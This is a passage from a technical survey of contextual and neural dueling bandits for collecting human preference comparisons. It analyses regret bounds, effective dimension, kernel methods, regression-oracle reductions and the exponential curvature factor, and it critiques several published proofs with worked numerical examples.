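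The main difficulty in the proof is bounding the length of the fitted output weights. For numerical rewards, the learner fits these weights by least squares, and an explicit formula gives the bound. Logistic regression has no such formula, so Oh and colleagues first prove a loose bound that grows like √t, then use it together with the large width to derive one that does not grow with t. If a constant bound were available from the start, T³ would be enough.

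The rest of their regret bound is of order

√(dT) + d√(Σ σₜ²),

where σₜ² = p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome when the first option wins with probability p. This improves on d√T if most outcomes are nearly certain. But under the BTL model, a learner with low regret mostly compares options with similar rewards, for which the variance is close to its maximum of 1/4. The sum then grows like T/4, and the bound is again of order d√T.

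In an experiment in which the better option always won, using the variance reduced the average regret after 200 rounds from 0.199 to 0.017. With a network of width 100, the new algorithms also had lower regret than those of Verma and colleagues on three synthetic reward functions with noisy comparisons.

### Answers that arrive late

The standard protocol assumes that the learner sees each answer before the next round, which is unrealistic if people need time to judge responses. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, allow random delays and discard any answer that takes more than M rounds. They keep the NTK assumptions and still pair the greedy option with an optimistic challenger. If an answer arrives in time with probability ρ, their regret bound is of order (M/ρ)·κd̃√T. With M = 50 and ρ = 0.8, the delay factor M/ρ is 62.5.

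The loss records 1/ρ when an answer arrives and the first option wins, and 0 otherwise, including when the answer is missing. For example, if the first option wins 60% of the time and half of the answers arrive (ρ = 0.5), the average recorded value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6, which is the true win rate. But if delays are unrelated to the outcomes, leaving out the missing comparisons also gives an unbiased fit, so the theory does not explain why the new method beat a baseline that did this.

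Besides the synthetic tests, one experiment involved choosing prompts for a language model. Each of 29 tasks had 500 candidate prompts, and a prompt's reward was the model's accuracy on 50 validation examples. The neural network took prompt embeddings as input. Averaged over the tasks, the delay-aware neural method had lower regret than both the baseline that left out missing answers and one that filled them in with the network's predictions.

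### Choosing the prompts as well

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Neural-ADB, an algorithm that collects comparisons for training a final policy. Following Das and colleagues, it picks the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses. It then uses one of the neural dueling rules to select two responses to that prompt, which may differ from the most uncertain pair. After T comparisons, the policy gives every prompt the response with the highest predicted reward. The stated guarantee is that the policy's worst gap over all prompts is of order √(d̃/T), for fixed κ and up to logarithmic factors.

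The proof does not establish this rate. It bounds the largest remaining width through the smallest eigenvalue of V_T and assumes this eigenvalue grows in proportion to T. But each comparison adds information in only one direction. As long as the network has more weights than the learner has comparisons, some direction stays unmeasured, and the smallest eigenvalue remains at its starting value. The theorem's condition on network width guarantees that this is the case. Even with more comparisons than weights, the eigenvalue could grow at most in proportion to T divided by the number of weights, because the feature differences have bounded length.

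A weaker guarantee holds if the learner always plays the most uncertain pair across all prompts. With fixed features, widths never increase, so the largest width at the end is at most the average width of the pairs played. The potential lemma bounds this average by √(2c₀d̃/T). Multiplying by β gives a worst gap of order κd̃/√T for bounded S, provided the network is wide enough.

Verma, Lin and colleagues also carry over the regret bound from *Neural Dueling Bandits*, but Neural-ADB excludes the first response when it chooses the second. It can therefore never pair the best response with itself, so its two-arm regret grows linearly if the best response is always better than the others by at least a fixed amount. The original algorithm avoids this problem because it allows both responses to be the same.

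Neural-ADB was tested on square, sine and cosine rewards with 20 features, 10 options and a network of width 50. The experiments compared it with random selection and earlier active methods, including neural versions of some of these. The optimistic version of Neural-ADB had the smallest worst gap for the square and sine rewards but not for the cosine. Its average gap and regret were the lowest for all three.

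## Checking that the effective dimension is small enough

The neural dueling bound of Verma and colleagues is of order κd̃√T + S√(λκd̃T). Even a network of the required width therefore has no useful guarantee if the effective dimension d̃ or the norm S grows too fast. d̃ depends on the architecture and on which prompts and responses arrive, and S also depends on the true reward.

Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … be the eigenvalues of Σ zzᵀ, summed over the feature differences z of all candidate pairs. Then

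d̃ = log det(I + (1/(λκ)) Σ zzᵀ) = Σ log(1 + ℓᵢ/(λκ)).

An unexplored direction adds nothing to d̃ and a heavily explored one adds only a logarithmic term, so d̃ becomes large when the data spread over many directions. If d̃ grows like T^a, the first term of the bound grows like T^(a + 1/2), which is sublinear only if a is below 1/2. With a fixed number of features, d̃ grows only logarithmically, but this is not guaranteed for a network with more weights than comparisons.

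### Fifty directions are already too many

Suppose each of T = 10,000 rounds offers a single pair, every z has length 1, and all constants in the bound equal 1. If the pairs use 50 directions equally, each eigenvalue is 200 and d̃ = 50 × log 201, or about 265. The bound d̃√T is then about 26,500, which is worse than the trivial bound T. Even with this favourable spectrum, where d̃ grows only logarithmically with T, the bound falls below T only after about 164,000 rounds. At T = 10,000, it is below T only if the pairs use at most 15 directions equally.

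If the spectrum is flat, each pair has its own direction, so d̃ = 10,000 × log 2, or about 6,900, and the bound is about 690,000. Collecting more data does not help, because in this case the bound grows like T^(3/2).

Offering more options adds pairs to the sum. With five options, each round has ten pairs. If all the pairs had length 1 and used the same fifty directions equally, d̃ would rise only to 380. But if the features of all options in all rounds were orthonormal, d̃ would be 40,000 × log 6, or about 72,000.

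Papers also define the effective dimension differently. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, introduced NeuralUCB, an optimistic algorithm for bandits with numerical rewards. They divide the log-determinant by log(1 + TK/λ), so that it never exceeds the number of features, and multiply the logarithm back in when they state the regret. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, add up ℓᵢ/(ℓᵢ + λ), which roughly counts the directions with eigenvalues above λ. For the spectrum with fifty directions, the undivided log-determinant is 265, the NeuralUCB version is 29, and the sum is 50. A value computed with one paper's definition therefore can't be used in another paper's formula.

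A learner can track the log-determinant of the pairs it has played, much as NeuralUCB does to set its exploration bonus. If this log-determinant grows more slowly than √T, doubling the number of comparisons should multiply it by less than √2, about 1.41. For the fifty directions, going from 5,000 to 10,000 rounds multiplies it by 1.15. This test can reveal a problem early, but it cannot prove that later prompts will be equally favourable. It also omits the unplayed pairs that Verma and colleagues include in d̃, although the linear proof needs only the played ones.

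### When the bound is of order T

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, proved that the regret bounds for NeuralUCB and for a similar algorithm based on Thompson sampling can be of order T. Up to constants, the NeuralUCB bound is

√T · (D + S√(λD)), with D = log det(I + H/λ),

where H is the kernel matrix of all TK inputs. Let the vector r list the true rewards of these inputs, and suppose its inner product with every unit eigenvector of H is at least a constant ξ. Eigenvalues well above λ then make D large, and those well below λ make S large. Changing λ cannot solve both problems, because a larger λ reduces D but also multiplies the second term.

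From this, Deb and colleagues derive a lower bound of ξT√K on the regret bound, with ξ = 1/√2. They describe r as a vector at 45 degrees to every eigenvector, which is impossible in more than two dimensions, but the proof needs only the inner products. Rewards between −1 and 1 can satisfy this condition if ξ shrinks logarithmically. A tighter use of Cauchy–Schwarz in the same proof gives a larger lower bound of ξKT^(3/2).

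Their second argument concerns an assumption that Verma and colleagues share, namely that the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0. If λ₀ stays fixed as T grows, all TK eigenvalues are at least λ₀, so D is at least TK·log(1 + λ₀/λ), which is linear in T. The same reasoning works for pairs. The K options in a round have K − 1 independent differences, and summing over all pairs weights each of these directions by K. Therefore

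d̃ ≥ T(K − 1)·log(1 + Kλ₀/(λκ)).

With T = 10,000, K = 5, λ₀ = 0.01 and λκ = 1, this gives about 1,950, whereas d̃ would have to be below 100 for the bound to improve on the trivial one. A sublinear bound thus requires λ₀ to shrink faster than 1/√T. But one of the width conditions contains 1/λ₀⁴, as Zhou and colleagues show in their version of the proof. If λ₀ shrinks like 1/√T, that condition rises from T⁴ to T⁶, which is still below the T¹⁴ that Verma and colleagues need for other reasons.

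Deb and colleagues call these results order-T regret, but the results only show that a theorem's upper bound on regret is at least of order T. The algorithms may perform much better than their theorems guarantee. Deb and colleagues' own algorithms avoid the effective dimension by using regression oracles.

### Growth rates for ReLU and smoother networks

The maximum information gain Γ(T) is the largest log-determinant that any T inputs from a given set can produce. It gives a rate that holds whatever inputs arrive. For ReLU networks with inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, Salgia and colleagues report that the best known upper bound, up to logarithms, is

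Γ(T) ≤ T^((d−1)/d).

This rate follows from how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−b), the kernel matrix for T inputs has eigenvalues of about T·i^(−b), and roughly T^(1/b) of them exceed 1. For the ReLU kernel, b = d/(d − 1), which is barely above 1 when d is large. Exponential decay gives logarithmic growth, although Deb and colleagues attribute such growth to polynomial decay.

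Comparisons do not change the rate. Since (u − v)(u − v)ᵀ is at most 2uuᵀ + 2vvᵀ, the log-determinant for T pairs is at most the log-determinant for the 2T separate inputs with λ halved.

With d = 10, the ReLU rate makes Γ√T of order T^1.4. Even with d = 2 it is of order T, so this approach never gives a sublinear bound when inputs can lie anywhere on the sphere. Salgia and colleagues also analyse smoother activations, max(0, u)^s, where s = 1 is the ordinary ReLU. Their regret rate implies an information gain of order T^((d−1)/(d+2s−2)). The table gives the exponents of T for d = 10.

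| Activation power s | Γ(T) | Γ(T)·√T | √(Γ(T)·T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The third column is sublinear only if s exceeds d/2. With 4,096 inputs, s would have to be at least 2,049. A smoother activation also means the theorem covers fewer rewards, since a reward must be correspondingly smooth to have a bounded norm.

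Real prompts may produce a much smaller log-determinant than the worst case. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) notes that the effective dimension has a good bound if the inputs nearly lie in a low-dimensional subspace of the kernel's feature space. This condition is demanding. Suppose each feature vector has length 1 and lies in a k-dimensional subspace, except for a remainder with squared length η². With λ = 1, the log-determinant is at most k·log(1 + T/k) + Tη². For k = 10 and T = 10,000, the first term is 69, so keeping this bound below 100 requires η² to be at most about 0.003, which means the subspace must contain about 99.7% of each vector's squared length.

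### The eluder dimension gives no escape

In kernel spaces, switching to the eluder dimension does not avoid this growth. In *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension*, Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021) consider all functions with kernel norm at most S. They set λ = (ε/2S)² and define the critical information gain as the smallest number of queries k at which the maximum log-determinant is at most ck, for a fixed constant c. The eluder dimension at scale ε is below the critical information gain for c = log(3/2). Up to a logarithmic factor, it is at least the critical information gain for any c above log 2.

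Let V be λI plus the sum of xxᵀ over the earlier queries. If a new query x is ε-independent of the earlier ones, adding it multiplies the determinant of V by more than 3/2. To prove this, let v be the difference between the weight vectors of the two functions that disagree at x. Since v has length at most 2S, vᵀVv is at most 2ε². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the squared width xᵀV⁻¹x then exceeds 1/2, and adding x multiplies the determinant by one plus the squared width. Conversely, a query that more than doubles the determinant must be ε-independent.

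For the ReLU kernel, the eigenvalue decay gives an eluder dimension of very roughly (2S/ε)^(2(d−1)). With d = 10, S = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10²³. The equivalence requires the class to contain every function in the ball. A small subset, such as the parity functions, can have a much lower eluder dimension.

### The norm of the true reward

The other quantity in the bound is S = √(2rᵀH⁻¹r). If H has eigenvalues hᵢ and unit eigenvectors uᵢ, then

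S² = 2 Σ (uᵢ·r)²/hᵢ.

Reward differences along well-explored directions add little to S, while those along directions with small eigenvalues add a lot. Take 50,000 inputs with an average squared reward of 0.25, so that r has squared length 12,500. If r lies along one direction with eigenvalue 25,000, S is 1. If 1% of its squared length lies along directions with eigenvalue 0.01, that part alone raises S to about 158. With ten times as many inputs and the same proportions, S would be about 500, so it grows like √T. For S = 158, T = 10,000, d̃ = 100 and all constants 1, the term S√(d̃T) is about 158,000.

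Zhou and colleagues give a condition that prevents this growth. If the true reward has finite norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), then √(rᵀH⁻¹r) never exceeds that norm, however many inputs arrive. For the ReLU kernel on the sphere, a finite norm requires the reward to have roughly d/2 derivatives, or about five for d = 10. A single ReLU unit has a discontinuous first derivative, so the theorem gives no uniform bound on S even for a reward that a network with one hidden unit could represent exactly.

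The learner also needs an upper bound on S to set β. If this bound is too low, the confidence set may exclude the true reward, and if it is too high, the learner explores too much. The learner cannot determine S from the observed comparisons, because S depends on the true rewards of all inputs.

### Removing one factor by elimination

An algorithm that discards poor options in stages can replace Γ√T by √(ΓT), much as Sta'D, the staged algorithm for linear dueling bandits, saves a factor of √d. In a staged algorithm, the queries used for each estimate do not depend on the noise in their answers. For such queries, Salgia and colleagues prove a confidence bound in which the noise contributes only √(log(1/δ)) to β. The sum of the widths still contributes √(ΓT).

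*Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (2021) used a staged version of NeuralUCB to obtain the first sublinear regret bound for general sequences of contexts. For ReLU networks the rate is T^((2d−1)/(2d)), or T^0.95 for d = 10. Halving the bound on average regret takes 2^(2d) times as many rounds, which is about a million times as many for d = 10 and about 10^2,466 times as many for d = 4,096.

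Salgia and colleagues add that staged algorithms tend to perform poorly in experiments because they explore too much. Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, limits exploration by using both upper and lower confidence bounds. In their tests, it outperformed neural Thompson sampling and both the standard and staged versions of NeuralUCB. All these algorithms receive numerical rewards.

### Kernelised dueling bandits

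Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, achieve the √(ΓT) rate with comparisons. They assume a known kernel k and a true reward with bounded norm. The similarity of two pairs (x, x′) and (y, y′) is then

k(x, y) + k(x′, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y),

which is the inner product of their feature differences. The maximum-likelihood fit with a norm penalty is a weighted sum of one kernel function per past comparison, so the learner can find it by solving a convex problem instead of training a network.

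Their algorithm, MR-LPF, works in phases. Within a phase, it repeatedly plays the most uncertain pair among the remaining options. This choice depends on which pairs it has played but not on the answers in that phase. At the end of the phase, it fits the reward and discards every option unlikely to be the best. Later phases therefore mostly compare options with similar rewards, which also removes κ from the regret rate.

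Kayal and colleagues compare their bound with two earlier ones, Γκ²√T for the MaxMinLCB algorithm and (ΓT)^(3/4) for POP-BO. The table gives the values of all three for T = 10,000, with every constant, including κ, set to 1.

| Regret bound | Fifty equal directions (Γ = 265) | Flat spectrum (Γ = 6,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Γκ²√T | 26,500 | 690,000 |
| (ΓT)^(3/4) | 66,000 | 760,000 |
| √(ΓT) | 1,600 | 8,300 |

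Only the last bound is below the trivial value of 10,000, and only slightly so for the flat spectrum. For common kernels, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of numerical observations needed.

The main limitation is that the set of options must stay the same in every round, because discarding an option is useful only if it would otherwise return. The theorem can therefore apply to choosing one system prompt from a fixed list, but not to answering a new user prompt in each round. Sta'D allows the options to change, but it uses known features in a finite-dimensional space.

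A known kernel also rules out learned features. Using the neural tangent kernel as the known kernel would remove the width condition, because no network would need training. Zhou and colleagues describe a variant of NeuralUCB that fits only the network's linear approximation around its initial weights. Its regret bound is comparable, but they expect it to perform worse than the trained network, since the kernel does not seem to capture everything a network can learn.

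### Exploring with the last layer

Another way to avoid d̃ is to compute widths from the last hidden layer alone. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for numerical rewards, in Neural-LinUCB. The learner retrains the hidden layers periodically and uses the last one's d outputs as features for an optimistic linear bandit.

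The regret bound has two parts. The first is of order d√T, as for linear rewards. The second covers the error in the learned features and is of order

ℓ·d^(5/2)·T·E/m^(1/6), with E = √((r − r̃)ᵀH⁻¹(r − r̃)),

where r̃ lists the network's predictions and ℓ limits how fast the gradients change with the input. If ℓ and E stay constant, a width of m ≥ T³ reduces the second part to order √T. But E contains the same inverse matrix as S. If the prediction errors have a fixed average size and lie along directions with eigenvalues near 1, E grows like √T and the required width rises to T⁶.

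The assumption that ℓ is constant is also a problem. Each gradient has length of order √m, and if λ₀ is positive, so does the difference between the gradients at two distinct inputs. Then ℓ must be at least of order √(λ₀m). With ℓ this large, the second part of the bound grows like m^(1/3), so widening the network makes the bound worse. The published √T rate therefore appears to require a constant ℓ, which wide networks with this initialisation do not have.

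On three classification datasets turned into bandit problems, with 15,000 rounds and a network of width 2,000, Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB and ran 2.6 to 24 times as fast. NeuralUCB was at a disadvantage because Xu and colleagues had to replace its large matrix with the diagonal to make it feasible to compute. At this width, T/m^(1/6) is about 4,200, compared with 122 for √T, so the theorem does not explain the good results.

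Oh and colleagues, whose dueling version has a similar leftover term, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d unknown features. Any reward satisfies this assumption, because the first feature could be the reward itself. The restriction is on how well the trained network approximates the reward. Even if the approximation error stays bounded, the leftover term is of order d³ at their required width. With 4,096 features, d³ is about 7 × 10¹⁰, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic number of human comparisons.

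## Using a regression oracle instead of confidence widths

The eluder and effective dimensions are large when plausible reward functions could still disagree about many future queries. The learner's predictions may be much more accurate than these dimensions suggest. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) bounds the regret of ordinary bandits by the learner's actual prediction errors, without a confidence set. Its method turns any online regression algorithm into a bandit algorithm. Saha and Krishnamurthy's MinMaxDB adapts this method to comparisons and has regret of order √(KT·Reg), where K is the number of options per round and Reg is the total excess error of the regression method.

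### Predicting each comparison

An online regression oracle receives a context and a pair of options, predicts the outcome, and then observes it. The outcome o is 1 if the first option wins and −1 if it loses. Its average is the margin

m(a, b) = 2·P(a beats b | x) − 1,

which is 0.2 for an option that wins 60% of the time. The oracle competes with a class F of margin functions. For every sequence of contexts, pairs and outcomes, its predictions ŷₜ must satisfy

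Σ (ŷₜ − oₜ)² − min over f in F of Σ (f(xₜ, aₜ, bₜ) − oₜ)² ≤ Reg.

If F contains the true margin function, the expected sum of squared distances between the predictions and the true margins is also at most Reg. This is because the noise in an outcome adds the same expected amount to every squared error, so predicting ŷₜ instead of the true margin m raises the expected squared error by exactly (ŷₜ − m)².

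Vovk's aggregating algorithm achieves Reg = 2 log N for N candidate functions. It weights each candidate by the exponential of minus half its past loss and predicts close to the weighted average.

### Choosing the pair

In each round, MinMaxDB collects the predictions for all pairs in a K × K matrix Y. It then looks for probabilities p such that, for every option i,

Σ_b Y(i, b)·p(b) + 2/(γp(i)) ≤ 5K/γ,

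and draws both options independently from p. The sum is the predicted margin of option i over a random draw from p. If it is high, p(i) must be high too, and the second term prevents any probability from falling to zero. A larger γ means less exploration.

A solution always exists. Suppose an opponent picks a distribution q over the conditions, trying to make the average left-hand side large. By the minimax theorem, the learner does no worse than if it could see q first and copy it. Two independent draws from q have an average margin of zero, because m(a, b) = −m(b, a). The second terms average 2K/γ, so a right-hand side of 2K/γ is enough, and the published 5K/γ leaves room for numerical error. With 2K/γ, all K conditions hold with equality.

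For the prompt with rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, the BTL margins are 0.197 for the first response over the second, 0.422 for the first over the third, and 0.245 for the second over the third. If the oracle predicts these margins correctly, the exact solutions are as follows.

| γ | Probability of the response with reward 1.0 | With reward 0.6 | With reward 0.1 | Margin of the best response over a random draw |
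|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.454 | 0.316 | 0.230 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 0.864 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The last column is the best-response regret of the round, the expected margin of the strongest opponent over the learner's random choice.

When predictions are wrong, let eᵢ be the amount by which option i's true expected margin exceeds the predicted one. For any eᵢ,

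eᵢ ≤ 2/(γp(i)) + (γ/8)·p(i)·eᵢ².

The first term on the right cancels against the same term in the condition on p. The quantity p(i)·eᵢ² is at most the expected squared error on the sampled pair, since the learner itself draws option i with probability p(i). Hence

regret in the round ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/8) · (expected squared error on the sampled pair).

Summing over rounds and setting γ = 4√(KT/Reg) gives a total regret of at most √(KT·Reg). With the looser condition, Saha and Krishnamurthy state a bound of √(5KT·Reg) for T ≥ 4K·Reg.

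With three responses, 10,000 rounds and 26 billion candidate functions, Reg is 48, γ is 100 and the regret is at most 1,200, compared with a trivial bound of 10,000. If the second response actually beats the first by 0.197 but the oracle predicts the reverse, the regret of that round is 0.18. But the learner compares these two responses with probability 16%, so the expected squared error is 0.025. Since the expected squared errors sum to at most 48, there can be only about 2,000 such rounds.

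### What the reduction gains and costs

Foster and Rakhlin's example with N contexts, where optimism fails, shows why the eluder dimension is not needed. In each new context, a single rival function keeps the confidence width large, but a weighted average of all the candidate functions is almost exactly right. With a million contexts that each appear once, the optimistic learner's regret is 500,000. For comparisons under the BTL model, MinMaxDB's regret bound is about 7,400 in margin units, or at most 32,000 in two-arm regret.

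The reduction works for any class whose outcomes can be predicted online. The proof uses only m(a, b) = −m(b, a), so it does not require transitive preferences or a hidden reward. If there is a hidden reward, converting the bound to two-arm regret again multiplies it by only a small factor, at most 5.3 for B = 1.

The main drawback is the dependence on K. With margins linear in d features, Saha and Krishnamurthy get √(dKT·log(T/d)), whereas Sta'D's bound for linear rewards contains log K in place of K. The difference is a factor of about 2.4 for 16 responses and 33 for 10,000. For a single context and no assumptions on the preferences, log N is of order K² and the bound becomes √(K³T), although √(KT) is possible. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove a matching worst-case lower bound in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*.

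The regret bound also depends on the choice of oracle. For the BTL model with linear rewards, one efficient oracle has Reg of order κ²d·log T, which puts κ into the bound. Aggregating over a fine grid of weight vectors avoids κ, with Reg at most about 2d·log(1 + 2BT). With 4,096 features, 16 responses and B = 1, the resulting two-arm bound falls below the trivial one after about 3.6 million comparisons, compared with 5 × 10¹⁰ for the linear proof. But the grid has about (2T)^4,096 points, far too many to enumerate.

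### Asking fewer questions

MinMaxDB requests an answer in every round, which is expensive when people provide the answers. Sekhari and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. Their algorithm, AURORA, keeps a set of plausible functions and finds the best option under each. If the same option is best under all of them, AURORA plays it twice and requests no answer. Otherwise it compares two of the options that could be best. It samples these uniformly at first, then switches to MinMaxDB's rule once its estimated regret reaches a threshold of order √T.

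When each function is a difference of rewards, the learner can compute suitable probabilities without an optimisation step. Every option except the predicted best gets

p(a) = 1/(K + γ · (predicted reward gap to the best option)),

and the best option gets the rest.

The theorem assumes transitive preferences. Suppose also that the best option leads every other by at least Δ in every context. Up to logarithms, the two guarantees are then

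- regret at most min{√(KTβ), K²β²D/Δ};
- at most min{T, K³β³D²/Δ²} questions.

Here D is the eluder dimension and β is the squared radius of the set of plausible functions, which depends on the oracle's regret and on κ. In both cases the second expression is smaller when T exceeds K³β³D²/Δ². With K = 3, β = 48, D = 100 and Δ = 0.1, that takes about 3 × 10¹² rounds. AURORA may save questions much earlier, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

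A fixed Δ is also implausible for language models, since some prompts have two almost equally good responses. Sekhari and colleagues prove a version without this assumption, in which every round with a lead below a chosen threshold adds β to the second regret bound. They also show that any algorithm with worst-case regret of order √(KT) needs order T questions, the same order as asking every round, on some problem with Δ = √(K/T).

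Regret bounds that improve on √T therefore depend on the eluder dimension again. Jia, Qian and colleagues found the same for ordinary bandits with little noise. If the eluder dimension D is at most √(KT) and the total variance of the rewards is Λ, regret of order √(min(K, D)·Λ) + D is unavoidable when an adversary sets the variances before seeing the learner's choices.

### The decoupling coefficient

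Posterior sampling can also do without widths. The difficulty is that the sampled reward function selects the option it will be judged on, and it tends to select one that it overestimates. Past data, by contrast, limit its error on options that other samples selected. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the decoupling coefficient to relate the two errors. In the dueling version by Li and colleagues, it is a number dc such that, for every λ > 0,

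E[error on the function's own pair] ≤ λ·dc + (1/(4λ)) · E[squared error on an independently drawn pair].

Zhang also gives an example in which posterior sampling fails without the Feel-Good term. There are two options and N equally likely candidates. Every candidate gives the first option a reward of 0.5. The true candidate gives the second option a reward of 1, and the others give it less than 0.5. Almost every sample selects the first option, whose reward doesn't help the learner identify the true candidate. With N = 1,000, the expected regret after 1,000 rounds is at least 184. In a dueling bandit, the learner would mostly compare the first option with itself, which is just as uninformative. The Feel-Good term gives more weight to the one candidate that predicts a high reward, so the learner finds it after about √T rounds.

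Li and colleagues extend their regret bound to any bounded reward class that changes smoothly with its parameters. For N candidates with equal prior probability, the expected regret is of order

e^B·√(dc · log N · T).

In their theorem, dc appears outside the root, but their parameter choice and special cases require it inside. They evaluate dc in only two cases: it is d for linear rewards, and at most K(K − 1)/2, the number of distinct pairs, for any reward class with K options, including neural networks. With 16 responses, dc is at most 120, so √dc is at most about 11, compared with √K = 4 for MinMaxDB. For a network with a continuous prior over its weights, however, log N becomes a term that grows with the number of weights, and the learner would have to sample from the posterior over all of them.

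### The decision-estimation coefficient

The min-max step in MinMaxDB is a special case of what Foster and Rakhlin call the decision-estimation coefficient in their lecture notes. Given a prediction, the learner picks the distribution p that minimises the maximum, over all functions in the class, of regret minus γ times the expected squared prediction error. If this value is at most V in every round, the total regret is at most VT + γ·Reg. Saha and Krishnamurthy take the maximum over all possible preference matrices, which is why K appears. The maximum over the actual class can be much smaller. In the example with ten special options that encode the best of 1,024 ordinary ones, the minimising distribution plays the special options because comparing them quickly reveals prediction errors. For a neural reward class, finding this distribution would require a difficult search over networks in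 every round.

### Very large sets of options

A language model can produce far more responses than any algorithm could compare. For ordinary bandits, *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) replaces K, the number of options, with 1/h in the regret bound by weakening the benchmark. The learner can draw options from a base distribution, such as a language model's own responses, and its regret is measured only against policies that give no option more than 1/h times its base probability. With h = 0.01, the benchmark is roughly the average reward of the best 1% of responses.

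For pairwise comparisons, *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) reports regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms, over continuous sets of options, and K√T for K options. Both results use an offline oracle, which fits a fixed dataset instead of predicting an arbitrary sequence and so is closer to how developers train reward models. An earlier offline reduction for ordinary bandits needs only about log T fits, but as Deb and colleagues note, it requires contexts drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

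The √(dT) bound cannot hold for all linear rewards if d is the number of features, because Li and colleagues' lower bound of order d√T, for options that fill the unit ball, also applies to best-response regret, up to a factor that depends on B. The √(dT) bound must therefore apply to a narrower class or define d differently. Saha and Schapire limit their results to "special classes" in their presentation.

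### Neural networks as oracles

Deb and colleagues state that a wide neural reward model trained by online gradient descent achieves Reg of order log T, which would give regret of order √(KT) for ordinary bandits. Their theorem requires smooth activations, a positive definite NTK matrix and a width that grows polynomially with T. The learner must also keep the weights within a fixed distance of their initial values and add a small random perturbation to the output.

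This result cannot hold for comparisons, because its proof implies that the total squared error on the observed outcomes is also of order log T. If an option wins 60% of the time and the outcome is 1 or 0, any prediction made in advance has an expected squared error of at least 0.24. Over 10,000 such comparisons, the expected total is at least 2,400.

The faulty step appears to be the claim that each round's loss grows quickly in every direction away from its minimum. Most changes to the weights barely affect the output on that round's input. The random perturbation makes the loss grow in those directions too, but only at a rate of order 1/√m for a network of width m, and the proof requires a rate that does not shrink with m. A second theorem, for a logarithmic loss, also requires outcomes strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes wins and losses.

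The algorithms still did well in experiments. The version with logarithmic loss had the lowest regret on all six classification datasets, under a schedule that favoured the classes on which each algorithm was doing worst. But these tests used ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, no perturbation and noiseless rewards.

A slower rate does extend to comparisons. Saha and Krishnamurthy list oracles with Reg of order √T for functions of bounded norm in a kernel space, and for increasing functions of a linear score. The bound for the second kind does not depend on the number of features, so it also covers the BTL model when the true reward has bounded kernel norm. The regret is then of order √K·T^(3/4) and does not depend on the effective dimension or κ. For the ReLU kernel with ten-dimensional inputs, the staged version of NeuralUCB guarantees only regret of order T^0.95. With five options, T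 = 10,000 and all constants equal to 1, the oracle bound is about 2,200, well below the trivial bound of 10,000. However, it requires the reward to have bounded norm, which is a strong condition for this kernel.

Outside the kernel regime, the oracle can still aggregate over a cover of the network's weights, but Reg is then roughly twice the number of weights times log T. For a model with 7 billion weights and 16 responses per prompt, the bound √(KT·Reg) falls below T only after about 7 × 10¹² comparisons. The oracle would also have to average the predictions of every network in the cover.

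## Strong preferences carry little information: removing the exponential factor

Many regret bounds for dueling bandits contain the inverse curvature κ, which grows exponentially with the reward scale B because win probabilities saturate. When one response is far better than another, it wins almost every comparison, so the outcomes carry little information about the size of the reward gap. A gap of 5 gives a win probability of 99.3% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so a learner needs thousands of comparisons to tell the two gaps apart.

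In the table, the learner underestimates the largest possible gap, 2B, by 1. The excess loss is the average amount by which the log loss of this estimate exceeds that of the true gap. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for this excess to add up to 5. We compute κ as 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B).

| B | Largest gap | Chance that the better response wins | κ | Excess loss per comparison | Comparisons for a total of 5 |
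|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 0.067 | 75 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 0.0018 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 0.000033 | 150,000 |

If the two responses are equally good, an error of 1 in the gap has an excess loss of 0.12, and 42 comparisons are enough.

### Where κ enters the bounds

The regret bound for general reward classes is of order κ√(D · log N · T). The factor κ appears because the proof converts errors in win probability into errors in reward gaps. Under this bound, the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average regret grows as κ². Raising B from 1 to 3 multiplies that number by about 1,800, and raising it from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 5.3 million.

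Whether a learner has to wait this long depends on which pairs it compares. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, r_max − 2 and r_max. A reference policy almost always produces the worst one. The learner compares each response from its own policy with one from the reference policy, as some published algorithms do. Both good responses beat the worst one practically every time, so these comparisons do not show which of the two is better. With probability at least 1/64, the learner's policy stays at least 0.01 below the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for up to e^(r_max)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds for r_max = 10 and 240 million for r_max = 20. If the learner compared the two good responses directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

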